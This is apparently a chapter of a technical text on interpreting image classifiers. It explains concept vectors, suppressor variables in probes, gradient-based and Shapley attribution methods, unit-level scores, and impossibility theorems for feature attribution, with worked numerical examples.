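TCAV takes its concept vector from a classifier's weights, but a large weight on a unit doesn't mean that the unit encodes the concept. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues explained this problem for brain recordings in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (2013). A surgeon who relied on such weights might cut in the wrong place. Their simplest example also applies to two units in a network.

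Suppose that ink adds 1 to unit 1 and nothing to unit 2, while the darkness of the photograph adds the same amount to both units.

| Photograph | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 1 − unit 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark, with ink | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Pale, with ink | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Dark, no ink | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Pale, no ink | 2 | 2 | 0 |

Unit 1 can't identify ink by itself, because it is more active on the dark photograph without ink than on the pale one with ink. Subtracting unit 2 removes the effect of darkness and leaves a perfect ink detector, so the best probe has the weights (1, −1). Unit 2 has the same activations, 5 and 2, with or without ink, so these weights are misleading as a guide to what the units encode. Their equal size would suggest that ink matters equally to both units.

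Statisticians call a variable like unit 2 a suppressor. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) traces the term to the 1970s. A suppressor improves the prediction because it contains information about the noise. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) explains that such a variable is not associated with the label by itself but becomes associated with it once the other variable is known. For example, if unit 1 has an activation of 5, a low value in unit 2 makes ink more likely.

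A unit that doesn't differ between the classes can even have the larger weight. In a second example from Haufe and colleagues, the two classes differ only in channel 1, whose correlation with the label is 0.83, while channel 2 has a correlation of 0.04. Because the noise in the two channels is correlated, the best classifier gives channel 2 twice the weight of channel 1. Its output has a correlation of 0.92 with the label.

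These weights are correct in one sense, since the probe's output does depend on unit 2. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* argues that a feature should count as important only if it has a genuine statistical relationship with the target. One could reasonably reject that rule when the aim is to explain a model's output. But rejecting it doesn't help much here, because the output being explained is the probe's, and the researcher wants to know about the network. Barez and colleagues describe 2019 work by Dalvi and colleagues that used a probe's weights to identify units that had learned a concept, and this method could easily pick out a suppressor too.

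Haufe and colleagues also provide a correction. For a probe with weights w and output ŝ = w · x, they compute a pattern

a = Σₓ w / Var(ŝ),

where Σₓ is the matrix of covariances between the units. Apart from a scaling factor, each entry of a is the covariance between one unit's activation and the probe's output. In the ink example that covariance is 0.25 for unit 1 and 0 for unit 2, so the pattern points entirely along unit 1. In the second example, the weights (1, 2) likewise turn into a pattern proportional to (1, 0).

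They conclude that researchers can interpret weights directly only when the measured channels are uncorrelated, which is rare in brain recordings. It is also unlikely in a convolutional layer, where neighbouring curve detectors, for instance, respond to many of the same curves.

An unreliable direction can produce a high TCAV score for a concept that doesn't affect the classifier's output. Suppose the melanoma logit doesn't depend on unit 1 and falls by 1 whenever unit 2 rises by 1. Adding ink to a photograph affects only unit 1, so it doesn't change the logit. But the concept vector points along (1, −1). Moving the activations in that direction lowers unit 2 and raises the logit on every photograph, which gives a TCAV score of 1. Repeating the test with other random images wouldn't reveal the mistake if darkness varied in the same way among them, because the vector would have the same error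 each time.

### Concept vectors from average activations

Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, apply the correction to concept vectors. Instead of asking which weights best predict the concept from the activations, they ask which pattern best predicts the activations from the concept. For a yes-or-no label, the answer is simply a difference between averages:

v = (mean activations with the concept) − (mean activations without it).

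In the ink example, the averages are (4.5, 3.5) with ink and (3.5, 3.5) without, so the vector is (1, 0). This method doesn't require training a classifier or tuning any settings. It also avoids a problem of scale, which is that a classifier can give a very active unit a small weight because a small weight is enough to use its signal. Normalising the activations first would reduce this problem, but Pahde and colleagues say researchers commonly skip this step.

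They tested both kinds of vector on three convolutional networks, using images with known artificial features. In one dataset, they printed a timestamp on 1 per cent of the melanoma photographs to encourage the network to use it as a shortcut. They defined the true direction of a concept as the change in activations between paired images with and without it. In all 13 convolutional layers of VGG16, the difference between averages was closer to this direction than the classifier's weights were. This is unsurprising, because the average of those changes is nearly the same as a difference between averages.

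A test with synthetic birds is more informative. Each of ten categories had one defining part, such as a particular wing, while the other parts varied at random, so a network had to use the defining part to classify the birds. On VGG16 and EfficientNet-B0, average-based vectors gave TCAV scores as far from 0.5 as possible, while vectors from classifier weights gave scores closer to 0.5. On ResNet18, both kinds reached the maximum distance. However, scores of 0 and 1 are equally far from 0.5, so this measure wouldn't penalise a vector that pointed the wrong way.

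Pahde and colleagues then retrained the networks with a penalty on sensitivity to the shortcut's direction. If the direction is right, the network should stop relying on the timestamp. When they printed the timestamp on every test image, retraining with the average-based vector raised ResNet18's accuracy from 54 to 73 per cent, while accuracy with vectors from classifiers reached at most 60 per cent. But with the average-based vector, accuracy on clean images fell from 84 to 76 per cent, a larger loss than with the other vectors. The choice of vector made no difference to ResNet18's accuracy on photographs containing real sticking plasters, probably because the plasters had little influence on that network even before retraining.

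The average-based vector is worse at detecting the concept. Along the direction (1, 0), the photographs with ink have values 6 and 3 and those without have 5 and 2, so no threshold separates them. The real networks showed the same trade-off, and Pahde and colleagues suggest keeping the classifier's weights to detect whether a concept is present.

Averages also reflect anything that tends to accompany the concept. If all the photographs with ink are dark and all those without are pale, the difference is (6, 5) − (2, 2), or (4, 3), and most of it comes from darkness. Pahde and colleagues leave separating correlated concepts to future work. In *ICON decomposition*, Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026) object to probes and both kinds of concept vector mainly because of such correlations.

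### Tracing a circuit to a probe

A probe can show that ink is decodable from a layer, but not how the network computes that information. A circuit traced to the melanoma logit shows what influences the diagnosis, which may not include ink. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026) combines the two methods by tracing a circuit to the probe's score.

They first train a linear probe for a concept, which gives a direction θ. They then replace the MLP blocks with a transcoder, a network similar to a sparse autoencoder that reproduces what the blocks compute using a small number of active features. Most circuit tracing of this kind follows the features' influence forward to an output logit. Palit and colleagues substitute

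S = θ · x,

where x is the residual stream at a chosen layer. The graph that results contains the features that made the concept detectable on one particular input.

The method was tested only on language models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, with probes for toxicity, sentiment, reasoning and truthfulness. One example is a harassment report that quotes a toxic message. The model may continue the report with a harmless word such as "removed", and a circuit traced to that word wouldn't explain how the model recognised the toxicity.

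For each input, they traced one graph to the probe and another to the next word, then ablated the features that appeared in only one of them. In Gemma, removing the features specific to the toxicity probe reduced its average score from 102.5 to 41.3 and never changed the next word. Removing the features specific to the next word always changed that word but lowered the toxicity score only to 101.8. A probe can therefore track something the model computes that has little effect on its immediate output. The separation was less clear for truthfulness. Removing the probe-specific features changed the next word in a quarter of cases in Gemma and barely changed the truthfulness score in Llama.

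The idea isn't specific to language. In an image classifier, a researcher could trace one circuit to an ink probe and another to the melanoma logit, and any units in both would be candidates for the route by which ink affects the diagnosis. But the probe's circuit would explain the probe's output, including whatever the probe uses to cancel noise. With the weights (1, −1), the circuit would contain units that detect darkness as well as units that detect ink, and a reader might mistake the darkness units for part of the network's ink detector.

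### Labelled images and computing time

Concept vectors need few images. Kim and colleagues used 30 per concept, taken from a search engine, for their dumbbell result, and the images don't have to come from the network's training data. However, Pahde and colleagues found that when the sets are small, vectors from classifiers depend more on the random seed and on how strongly training penalises large weights. *Network Dissection* needs far more human work, because someone has to outline each concept in the images.

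Fitting a probe takes little computation unless the layer is very large. Early layers of Inception v3, a successor to InceptionV1, have a few million activations per image, and a probe for 1,000 categories needs a weight for every pairing of activation and category. Alain and Bengio found that one such probe could take up several gigabytes, more than the network itself. A probe of that size may also memorise its training images, which would make its accuracy meaningless. For ResNet-50 they averaged each channel over all positions, which discards the location of each activation. For Inception v3 they kept 1,000 random activations per layer. This favours small layers, since some had only about 4,000 activations and one had 426,320.

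Saving the activations to disk also helps. Alain and Bengio could run about 100 images per second through ResNet-50, but they could read saved activations for 6,000 images per second. Testing another concept on the same images then requires only new labels and a new probe.

As with Cross-Layer Attribution, researchers can only test for concepts they have already thought of. A probe learns to reproduce the labels it is given, and TCAV measures sensitivity only along the directions a researcher has chosen to fit. Tests for rulers, hairs and sticking plasters could therefore all be negative on a melanoma network that relied on violet ink.

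## How attribution methods score pixels and internal units

To use an attribution method, a researcher chooses an image and an output, usually a category's logit, and the method gives every pixel or unit a score. The researcher doesn't have to name a concept in advance. Some scores measure how sensitive the logit is to a pixel, others measure the pixel's share of the logit, and others measure the effect of removing the pixel, so two methods can disagree without either being wrong.

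### Gradients and their variants

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, start from a linear model, S = w · I + b, where I is the image and S the logit. The weights w of such a model already show how strongly each pixel affects the score. A deep network isn't linear, but close to a particular image I₀ it behaves roughly like a linear model with the weights

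w = ∂S/∂I, computed at I = I₀.

Each pixel has three of these values, one per colour, and the saliency map shows the largest in absolute terms:

M(i, j) = max over colours of |w(i, j, colour)|.

If a pixel's gradients are 0.2 for red, −0.5 for green and 0.1 for blue, its score is 0.5. Computing the whole map takes a single backward pass. The map shows where a slight change would affect the logit most, which may not be where the evidence is. A patch of bare skin with no ink on it could score highly in the melanoma network because adding violet there would raise the logit.

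Two early variants change how the gradient passes back through each ReLU. Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus proposed deconvolution in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013), and *Striving for Simplicity* (2014) introduced guided backpropagation. Plain backpropagation zeroes the gradient wherever the ReLU's input was negative. Deconvolution ignores that input and zeroes negative gradients instead, while guided backpropagation zeroes the gradient in either case.

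| Input to the ReLU | Gradient from later layers | Plain gradient | Deconvolution | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| −1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| −1 | −0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both methods were meant to show which pattern in an image activates a chosen unit, and guided backpropagation produces much sharper pictures than the plain gradient. But *Striving for Simplicity* acknowledges that neither computes a true gradient, so the values don't correspond to any definite change in the logit. In *Grad-CAM*, Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) applied guided backpropagation to a photograph of a cat and a dog and got nearly the same map for "tiger cat" as for "boxer", so the map can't explain why the network preferred one category to the other.

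A further variant multiplies the gradient by the pixel's value:

score(i) = xᵢ × ∂S/∂xᵢ.

Multiplying the gradient by the pixel's value turns a rate of change into an estimate of the pixel's contribution. In a linear model without a bias, the scores add up exactly to the logit. In a network they can be badly wrong. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and is flat after that. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so x scores zero with or without the multiplication, even though changing x to 0 would lower the output from 1 to 0.

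### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues' remedy is to collect gradients on the way from a baseline image x′, such as an all-black one, to the real image x. Their method, integrated gradients, gives pixel i the score

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫ ∂F/∂xᵢ dα,

where F is the output, the gradient is the one at the image x′ + α(x − x′), and α runs from 0 to 1. For the function above, with a baseline of 0 and an input of 2, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second. The integral is 0.5, and multiplying by 2 gives a score of 1, which is exactly how much the output rose.

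The match is no accident. The scores always satisfy

Σ IGᵢ = F(x) − F(x′),

a property called completeness. If the melanoma logit is 5 on the photograph and 1 on the black image, the pixels' scores add up to 4. A computer approximates the integral by averaging the gradient at evenly spaced points along the path. Sundararajan and colleagues found that between 20 and 300 points usually bring the total to within 5 per cent of the right answer, and they advise users to check the sum and add points if it is off.

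Completeness fixes the sum of the pixel scores but not each pixel's share. A curved path between the same two images also gives complete scores, as *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) notes, but it may divide the total differently. Sundararajan and colleagues defend the straight path by arguing that it treats interchangeable pixels alike. However, *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) reports that later work found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims.

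### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, dates from 2015 and divides the logit without computing a gradient. It assigns the whole logit to the output as "relevance" and passes it back one layer at a time. Each unit j hands its relevance Rⱼ to the units that fed it, in proportion to what each one supplied:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (aᵢwᵢⱼ / Σₕ aₕwₕⱼ) × Rⱼ,

where aᵢ is the activation of unit i, wᵢⱼ is its weight into unit j, and h runs over all the units that feed j. If two units supplied 6 and 2 to a unit with relevance 4, they receive 3 and 1. The procedure ends at the pixels, and apart from relevance that goes to biases, the total stays the same at every layer.

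The layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) rule becomes unstable when a unit's inputs nearly cancel. If two units supply 5 and −4.9 to a unit with relevance 1, the denominator is their sum, 0.1, and they receive relevance scores of 50 and −49. Practical versions therefore add a small constant to the denominator or treat positive and negative inputs separately. As a result, "LRP" refers to a family of rules, which can produce different maps for the same prediction.

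Sundararajan and colleagues describe LRP and a related method, DeepLIFT, as replacing the gradient with a large step. This lets both methods cross flat regions where the gradient vanishes, but as a result their scores can depend on how a network is implemented as well as on the function it computes.

### Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM scores regions instead of pixels. It takes the activation maps Aₖ of one convolutional layer, usually the last, and gives each channel k a weight equal to the average gradient of the logit over the map's Z positions:

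αₖ = (1/Z) Σ ∂S/∂Aₖ(i, j).

It then adds up the weighted maps and sets negative values to zero:

L = ReLU(Σₖ αₖAₖ).

Suppose a layer has two channels, each with a 2-by-2 map. Channel 1 has the value 1 at the top left and a weight of 2. Channel 2 has the value 3 at the bottom right and a weight of −1. All other values are zero.

| Cell | 2 × channel 1 | −1 × channel 2 | Sum | After the ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
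| Top left | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Top right | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom left | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom right | 0 | −3 | −3 | 0 |

Only the top-left cell remains. If the logit responds linearly to these maps, with the same gradient at every position, the two channels together lower it by 1. The map no longer shows the evidence against the category, even though that evidence outweighs the evidence for it.

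Selvaraju and colleagues added the ReLU to show only what supports the category. Without it, the maps sometimes highlighted other objects and located the right one less accurately. Averaging the gradients can also hide a channel that affects the logit. If the channel raises the logit at the top of the image and lowers it equally at the bottom, its weight is zero and it drops out of the map.

VGG's last convolutional layer has only 14 by 14 positions, so the Grad-CAM map is coarse and looks blurry when enlarged. Selvaraju and colleagues' Guided Grad-CAM adds detail by multiplying this map by one from guided backpropagation, so the result also depends on that method's modified gradients.

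In a test of how well the maps locate objects, VGG-16's top category and a box drawn from the Grad-CAM map were together wrong for 56.5 per cent of ImageNet images, compared with 61.1 per cent when the box came from plain gradients. This is doubtful evidence that Grad-CAM explains the network better. A network may use the surroundings as well as the object, and a faithful map should then extend beyond the object's box. Sundararajan and colleagues found, for example, that their map for a cabbage butterfly also picked out the leaf.

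### Occlusion and Shapley values

Zeiler and Fergus also tried something more direct, which was to cover part of the image and see what happened to the output. For a patch P,

score(P) = S(x) − S(x with P covered).

Occlusion covers one patch of an image at a time and measures the actual change in the network's output. Moving a 16-pixel square across a 224-by-224-pixel image in steps of 8 pixels takes 729 runs of the network. Selvaraju and colleagues found that Grad-CAM produced similar maps with a small fraction of the computation. Occlusion can also miss features that matter. If an image has two ink strokes and either is enough for a high melanoma score, covering one doesn't change the output, so both strokes get an attribution of zero.

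Shapley values, from cooperative game theory, deal with this by considering combinations of pixels. Suppose we add the pixels to a baseline image one at a time, in some order, and record how much each one changes the output. A pixel's Shapley value is its average change over all possible orders. With the two strokes of ink, whichever is added first gets all the credit, so averaging over the orders gives each stroke half.

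Like integrated gradients, Shapley values add up to the change in output from the baseline, but they can divide that total differently. Sundararajan and colleagues compare the two methods on a function that returns the smaller of two inputs, with a baseline of zero for both and actual values of 1 and 3. The first input is always the smaller along the straight path from the baseline, so integrated gradients give it the whole output. Shapley values give each input one half, because the output stays at zero until both inputs have been changed to their actual values. The researchers consider the choice between these answers somewhat subjective.

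The main practical obstacle is the number of orders. A 100-by-100 image has 10,000 pixels, so a single order takes 10,000 runs of the network. Researchers therefore sample a few orders or group the pixels into larger regions. Most of the partly filled images are also unlike anything in the training data, and the network may respond to them oddly.

### From pixels to units

Suppose a pixel map of the melanoma photograph is bright along the ink. The network might be reacting to the violet colour, to a thin line or to the boundary between ink and skin, and the map would look the same in each case. Two units may also respond to the same spot with opposite effects that cancel, so the pixels there can score zero although both units matter. Each map covers only one photograph, so it doesn't show whether the same unit affects the network's output for another.

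Scores for hidden units address these problems, and most of the formulas still work with a layer's activations in place of the pixels. The simplest is gradient times activation, aₖ × ∂S/∂aₖ, summed over the positions in a channel's map. Cross-Layer Attribution is also based on this score. Like the pixel version, it misses a unit whose effect on the logit has levelled off. It can also overstate a unit's effect when the logit starts to rise only after the activation passes a threshold, because it multiplies the gradient by the whole activation, including the part below the threshold.

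Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, extended integrated gradients to hidden units. The conductance of a unit y is the part of the pixels' integrated gradients that flows through it:

Cond(y) = Σᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫ (∂F/∂y) × (∂y/∂xᵢ) dα.

The sum over pixels made this slow to compute. Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018), in *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance*, proved that it equals

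Cond(y) = ∫ (∂F/∂y) × (dy/dα) dα.

In this form, the program moves from the baseline to the image in small steps. It multiplies the change in the unit's activation at each step by the gradient of the output with respect to that unit, then adds up the results. Conductance is complete at every layer, meaning that the conductances of a layer's units add up to the difference between the output on the image and the output on the baseline. Leaving out the sum over i gives a unit's conductance for a single pixel, and a map of these values shows where in the image the unit's contribution came from.

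Leino, Sen and colleagues (2018), in *Influence-Directed Explanations for Deep Convolutional Networks*, use an average gradient instead. The internal influence of unit j is

χⱼ = average over images of ∂g/∂zⱼ,

where z holds the layer's activations and g is the quantity to explain. The researcher chooses the images. A single photograph gives the plain gradient, and all the photographs in a category show which units matter to that category in general. The images between a baseline and a photograph give something close to integrated gradients, but without the multiplication by the change in activation.

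Three toy networks, each with a single ink unit, show that this multiplication makes a large difference. The unit's activation, a, changes steadily from the baseline to the photograph, and the table gives the internal influence averaged over the same path.

| The melanoma logit | a, baseline to photograph | Change in logit | Gradient × activation | Internal influence | Conductance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
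| Rises with a up to 1, then stays flat | 0 to 3 | 1 | 0 | 0.33 | 1 |
| Is zero until a passes 1, then rises with it | 0 to 1.1 | 0.1 | 1.1 | 0.09 | 0.1 |
| Equals a | 1 to 0 | −1 | 0 | 1 | −1 |

In the last row, the unit switched off and the logit fell as a result, yet internal influence is positive. Dhamdhere and colleagues count this as a wrong sign, but it is wrong only if the score is read as a contribution, because more activation in that unit would raise the logit. Conductance looks perfect in the table partly because the layer has only one unit, so completeness fixes its score. With several units, conductance has to divide the total among them, and other divisions would also satisfy completeness.

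Dhamdhere and colleagues also compared the measures by training small classifiers on only the InceptionV1 filters that each measure scored highest. They did this for four sets of five ImageNet categories. With five filters, the classifiers based on conductance averaged 69 per cent accuracy, compared with 57 for gradient times activation, 49 for internal influence and 47 for activation alone. With 20 filters, the gap between conductance and gradient times activation narrowed to four points, at 88 and 84 per cent. These classifiers are much like probes, so their accuracy doesn't show that the network used the selected filters.

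Some filters had high conductance for photographs from different categories. One in the mixed3a layer picks out glare, and one in mixed4c picks out red regions. A researcher comparing pixel maps would see bright patches in each photograph but would have to guess that the same filter was responsible for them.

Speed may also affect the choice of method. Using ten steps per image, Shrikumar and colleagues' program took 564 seconds to score units in a small digit classifier. DeepLIFT took 15 seconds for the same job, though the researchers say better batching would narrow the gap.

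### Neuron Shapley and concept relevance propagation

Amirata Ghorbani and James Zou defined the Shapley value of a unit in *Neuron Shapley* (2020). For a set of units S, let V(S) be the network's performance when the units in S work normally and every other unit gives a constant average output. The score of unit i is

φᵢ = average over orders of [V(S and i) − V(S)],

where S contains the units that come before i in the order. V can be accuracy on all images or on one category, so the score describes the unit's value to the network over a whole dataset and not its part in one prediction. Ghorbani and Zou estimate it by sampling orders, and concentrate the computation on units that might rank near the top.

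This definition suits networks with redundant units. For example, two identical ink units get equal, positive scores even if neither is necessary by itself. But the definition depends on partly disabled networks, which may behave in ways the intact network never does.

Reduwan Achtibat and colleagues' concept relevance propagation (2023) modifies LRP to produce a separate map for each unit in a chosen layer. Like LRP, it starts at a category's logit and works backward. At the chosen layer, it keeps one unit's relevance, sets the other units' relevance to zero, and continues down to the pixels. The maps for all the units in the layer add up to the ordinary LRP map. For the melanoma photograph, this could separate a unit that responds to violet from one that responds to the mole's border, even where the two overlap.

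To label a unit, Achtibat and colleagues collect the images on which it was most relevant to the output, rather than those that activated it most. The two sets can differ for a polysemantic unit. A unit that responds to cat faces and car fronts may be most active on cats, but the images on which it is most relevant to the category "sports car" should mainly show cars.

### Which pixels are enough

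A high score doesn't mean that a pixel is enough to produce the prediction, even together with other high-scoring pixels. Trędowicz, Struski and colleagues (2026), in *What Pixels Are Enough?*, search directly for a small set of pixels that preserves a chosen output. Their method, SEAMS, learns a mask M with a value between 0 and 1 for each pixel. It tests the mask on a composite image,

x̃ = M × x + M″ × x_distractor + N × x_blur,

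where the three weights add up to 1 at every pixel. The distractor is a distorted, recoloured copy of the same photograph, and x_blur is a heavily blurred one. The program adjusts the mask to minimise

average of ‖g(x̃) − g(x)‖² + λα,

where g is the output to preserve and the average runs over random crops, rotations and similar changes to the composite. The budget α is the mask's average value before the program cuts off anything above 1. Giving one pixel more therefore leaves less for the rest, and most values end up close to 0 or 1.

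Changing g changes the mask. When Trędowicz and colleagues preserved a category's probability, the mask picked out distinctive parts of the object. Preserving the CLS token gave a compact mask of the object, while preserving the patch tokens gave one that spread across the object.

One test on ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, kept the top 10 per cent of pixels and filled in the rest from their surroundings. With pixels ranked by SEAMS, the network gave the target category an average probability of 74 per cent, compared with 56 per cent for the best of nine other methods. SEAMS has an advantage here because it optimises for something very close to this test. More optimisation can also lower the score: in a separate comparison, 50 steps scored 79.6 and the full 500 scored 73.1, because longer runs shrink the mask and leave fewer pixels with a useful ranking.

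They also found that masks from a vision transformer and from ConvNeXt-Tiny, a convolutional network, had an overlap (IoU) of only about 0.13 when both preserved the category's probability. Masks from repeated runs on the same network overlapped by about 0.6, so random variation doesn't explain the difference. Two accurate classifiers can apparently need quite different parts of the same photograph.

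Several sets of pixels may each be sufficient, so a mask that leaves out a stroke of ink doesn't show that the network ignores it. Trędowicz and colleagues also warn that the pixels are sufficient only together with the composite. Where the mask is zero and the budget is small, the composite is mostly the blurred photograph, in which violet ink is still violet. The mask could therefore omit the ink if colour alone is enough to raise the melanoma score. The distractor's altered colours should discourage this, but they have little weight when α is low. A run of 2,000 steps takes about 40 seconds per image on a consumer graphics card.

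*EXP-CAM* (Suhail, Anand and Sethi, 2025) finds pixels that are sufficient for a prediction, then uses them to find a circuit. For each image, it trains a small autoencoder to produce a mask of zeros and ones. The training rewards masks that preserve the predicted category, the other probabilities and the activations in several layers, and penalises large or scattered masks. It also replaces the hidden pixels with random noise and penalises any change in the prediction.

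They then run the masked image e through the network and rank the channels in each layer by their energy,

E_c = √(Σ φ_c(e)²),

where φ_c is the channel's activation map and the sum runs over its positions. The top k channels become the circuit's units. A connection from channel s to channel d gets the score

‖W(s, d)‖₁ × E_s,

which is the sum of the absolute weights between them multiplied by the energy of s. Suhail and colleagues can also include gradients from the category's logit.

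For a photograph of an Entlebucher, a Swiss breed of dog, ResNet-18 needed only about 5 per cent of the pixels. Its confidence rose from 0.26 to 0.53 when it was given only those pixels. The paper interprets this as the benefit of removing an irrelevant background, but it also means that the network processed the masked image differently from the original, and the circuit describes how it processed the masked version.

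The scores also ignore the sign of the weights, so a connection that inhibits a channel ranks as high as one that excites it. Without the gradients, a channel can enter the circuit just by being active, whether or not it affects the predicted category. Suhail and colleagues describe the resulting subcircuit as sufficient for the prediction but report no experiment in which they switched off the other channels.

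The user also has a lot of control over the explanation through the penalty on the mask's area, which ranges from 5.3 to 80 across the paper's ImageNet examples. In one image of a dog, the mask included the leash, which the paper interprets as a sign of shortcut learning. With weaker penalties the masks cover more of the object, and with no penalty they resemble an outline of the whole object.

### Choosing a baseline, layer, sign and target

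Integrated gradients scale each pixel's score by the difference between the pixel and its baseline, so a black pixel always scores zero against a black baseline. Melanomas are often very dark, so the darkest parts of a mole would score little however much the network relied on them. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that contains no signal and gives a network output near zero. Noise would also qualify, but they suggest that black may give cleaner pictures of edges. Another option is to average the scores over many random baselines. *Integrated Gradient Correlation* (2024) shows that the scores then add up to the output minus its average over the baselines. The best baseline for studying ink may be the same photograph without it. Every unchanged pixel then scores zero, and the remaining scores add up to the ink's effect on the output.

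In early layers, the credit would go to colours and edges, and in later ones to parts of objects. Scores from different layers shouldn't be added together, because each layer divides up the same total. If a wheel unit acts on the logit through a car unit in the next layer, its conductance is counted again in the car unit's. The rule that a layer's conductances add up to the full difference assumes that everything passes through that layer, which isn't true inside a ResNet block, where the block's input also bypasses the layers within it. Selvaraju and colleagues found that Grad-CAM's maps of ResNet distinguished less well between categories at layers closer to the input.

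Absolute attribution scores show where the network is sensitive but not the direction of the effect. When Sundararajan and colleagues applied integrated gradients to a network that grades diabetic eye disease, the edges of lesions had positive scores and the interiors had negative ones, which suggested that the network detects the boundary. In absolute values, the edges and interiors would both have been bright. Adding up signed scores can hide sensitivity, because positive and negative values within a region or channel can cancel.

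The choice of target determines which prediction the scores explain. Simonyan and colleagues used the logit instead of the probability when generating images for a category, because a category's probability can also rise when the others' logits fall. But a unit that responds to skin might raise the logits for "melanoma" and "harmless" by 1 each, which would give it a high score for melanoma even though it has no effect on the choice between the two. Subtracting one logit from the other before computing the scores removes this effect, and Shrikumar and colleagues subtract the average over all categories for the same reason.

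Leino and colleagues used a photograph that VGG16 classifies as a sports car to show how much the choice of target can affect which units are most influential. When they explained the "sports car" score, the two most influential units in one layer responded to the wheel and the side of the car. When they explained the "sports car" score minus the "convertible" score, the most influential unit responded to the roof.

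## What mathematical results show about the scores

Methods can disagree about a unit even when none of them has made an error. Suppose a car classifier has three hidden units, a for wheels, b for windows and c for road, and computes

logit = min(1, a + b).

The road unit is active whenever the photograph contains a road, but its weight into the logit is zero. On a photograph of a car on a road, all three units have an activation of 1 and the logit is 1.

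| Analysis | Result | Claim it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient of the logit | 0 for every unit | The output is not sensitive to slight changes |
| Integrated gradients from zero | 0.5 for wheels, 0.5 for windows, 0 for road | Wheels and windows contribute equal shares |
| Removing any one unit | No change | No single unit is necessary |
| Removing wheels and windows together | The logit falls by 1 | The pair is necessary |
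| Keeping only wheels | The logit stays at 1 | Wheels are sufficient |
| Linear probe for road | Perfect accuracy, using c | Road is decodable |
| Ranking by activation | All three units tie for first place | All three units are active |

The gradient is zero because a + b is 2, past the point where the logit levels off. Integrated gradients average the gradient along a path that starts from zero. The logit rises to 1 by halfway along this path and then stays level, so the average gradient is 0.5 for both wheels and windows. Shapley values give the same scores, splitting the credit equally as they did for the two strokes of ink. Either wheels or windows alone would keep the logit at 1, so ablating one unit at a time would show no effect. Ranking units by activation would include the road unit, which has no effect on the logit.

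*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of attribution methods, explains many of their failures as cases where people used a method to answer a question that its definition doesn't address, often because they left a choice such as the baseline unstated. This explanation is fair to the methods but less reassuring for users, who usually start with a question and want to know whether the scores can answer it.

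### When complete scores are no better than guessing

A second car classifier has the logit 0.5a + 0.5b. On the same photograph, its logit is again 1, and integrated gradients again give 0.5, 0.5 and 0. The scores alone therefore can't distinguish the two networks, even though removing the wheel unit lowers the logit by 0.5 in the second network and doesn't change it in the first.

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove a much more general version of this in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. Their theorem covers methods that are complete and linear. Linear here means that if a model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature's score depends only on its own function. Integrated gradients and SHAP, a popular family of methods based on Shapley values, meet both conditions.

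The proof is easiest to follow with a single feature. Suppose the ink unit has an activation of 3 on a photograph, and the melanoma logit is 5. When the activation is zero, the logit is 1. Completeness then fixes the unit's score at 4. The score is the same whether the logit is rising as the activation passes 3 or has already peaked and is falling, and it is easy to build a ReLU network that does either. Changing the logit at the zero baseline would also change the score without affecting the network's behaviour near 3. Linearity extends the argument to networks with many features, since a model may depend on only one of them.

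The theorem treats the user as someone running a test. They want to decide between two ways the model might behave near an image, such as rising or falling with a feature, and they have only the attribution scores to go on. Sensitivity is the chance that they detect the behaviour when it is present, and specificity is the chance that they correctly report its absence, each taken for the least favourable model. For any complete and linear method,

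specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for both, and always answering "rising" gives 1 for one and 0 for the other. No way of interpreting the scores is guaranteed to do better.

The theorem holds if the feature can vary continuously over a range around its value, with at least part of the baseline outside that range, and if the class of models includes functions that behave in either way near the image and are piecewise linear elsewhere. The class of ReLU networks of moderate size meets the second condition. The theorem also applies to integrated gradients computed on a hidden layer's activations, because the layers above it are themselves a ReLU network.

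Several questions escape the result:

- For a sufficiently small change, the plain gradient reliably separates features that matter from those that don't, provided that the gradient exists at that image. Complete and linear methods can fail even here, because their scores also depend on what the model does far away, at the baseline.
- If the model is linear, the scores recover its behaviour exactly. A ResNet's logit is a weighted sum of its final channel averages, so scores for those averages are safe.
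- Completeness does answer one question, which is how far the output moves between the baseline and the image when everything changes at once. Two runs of the network would also answer it.
- A user can run the network repeatedly on altered images. For ten pixels and a model whose output can't change too steeply, Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that roughly 20,000 runs would detect a sensitivity of a given size more than 90 per cent of the time, with no false alarms. The number of runs grows exponentially with the number of features.

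The theorem is about the worst case, so the scores could in principle be more reliable on trained networks. Bilodeau and colleagues tested a family of very simple curves with one random coefficient and found that the sign of a complete and linear score disagreed with the direction of the curve between 25 and 50 per cent of the time. They also trained small convolutional networks on three image datasets, changed single pixels by up to 10 per cent of their range, and checked whether the scores predicted the effect. Integrated gradients and SHAP were close to chance, and so were the plain gradient and the other local methods. On tabular data, the local methods sometimes did much better.

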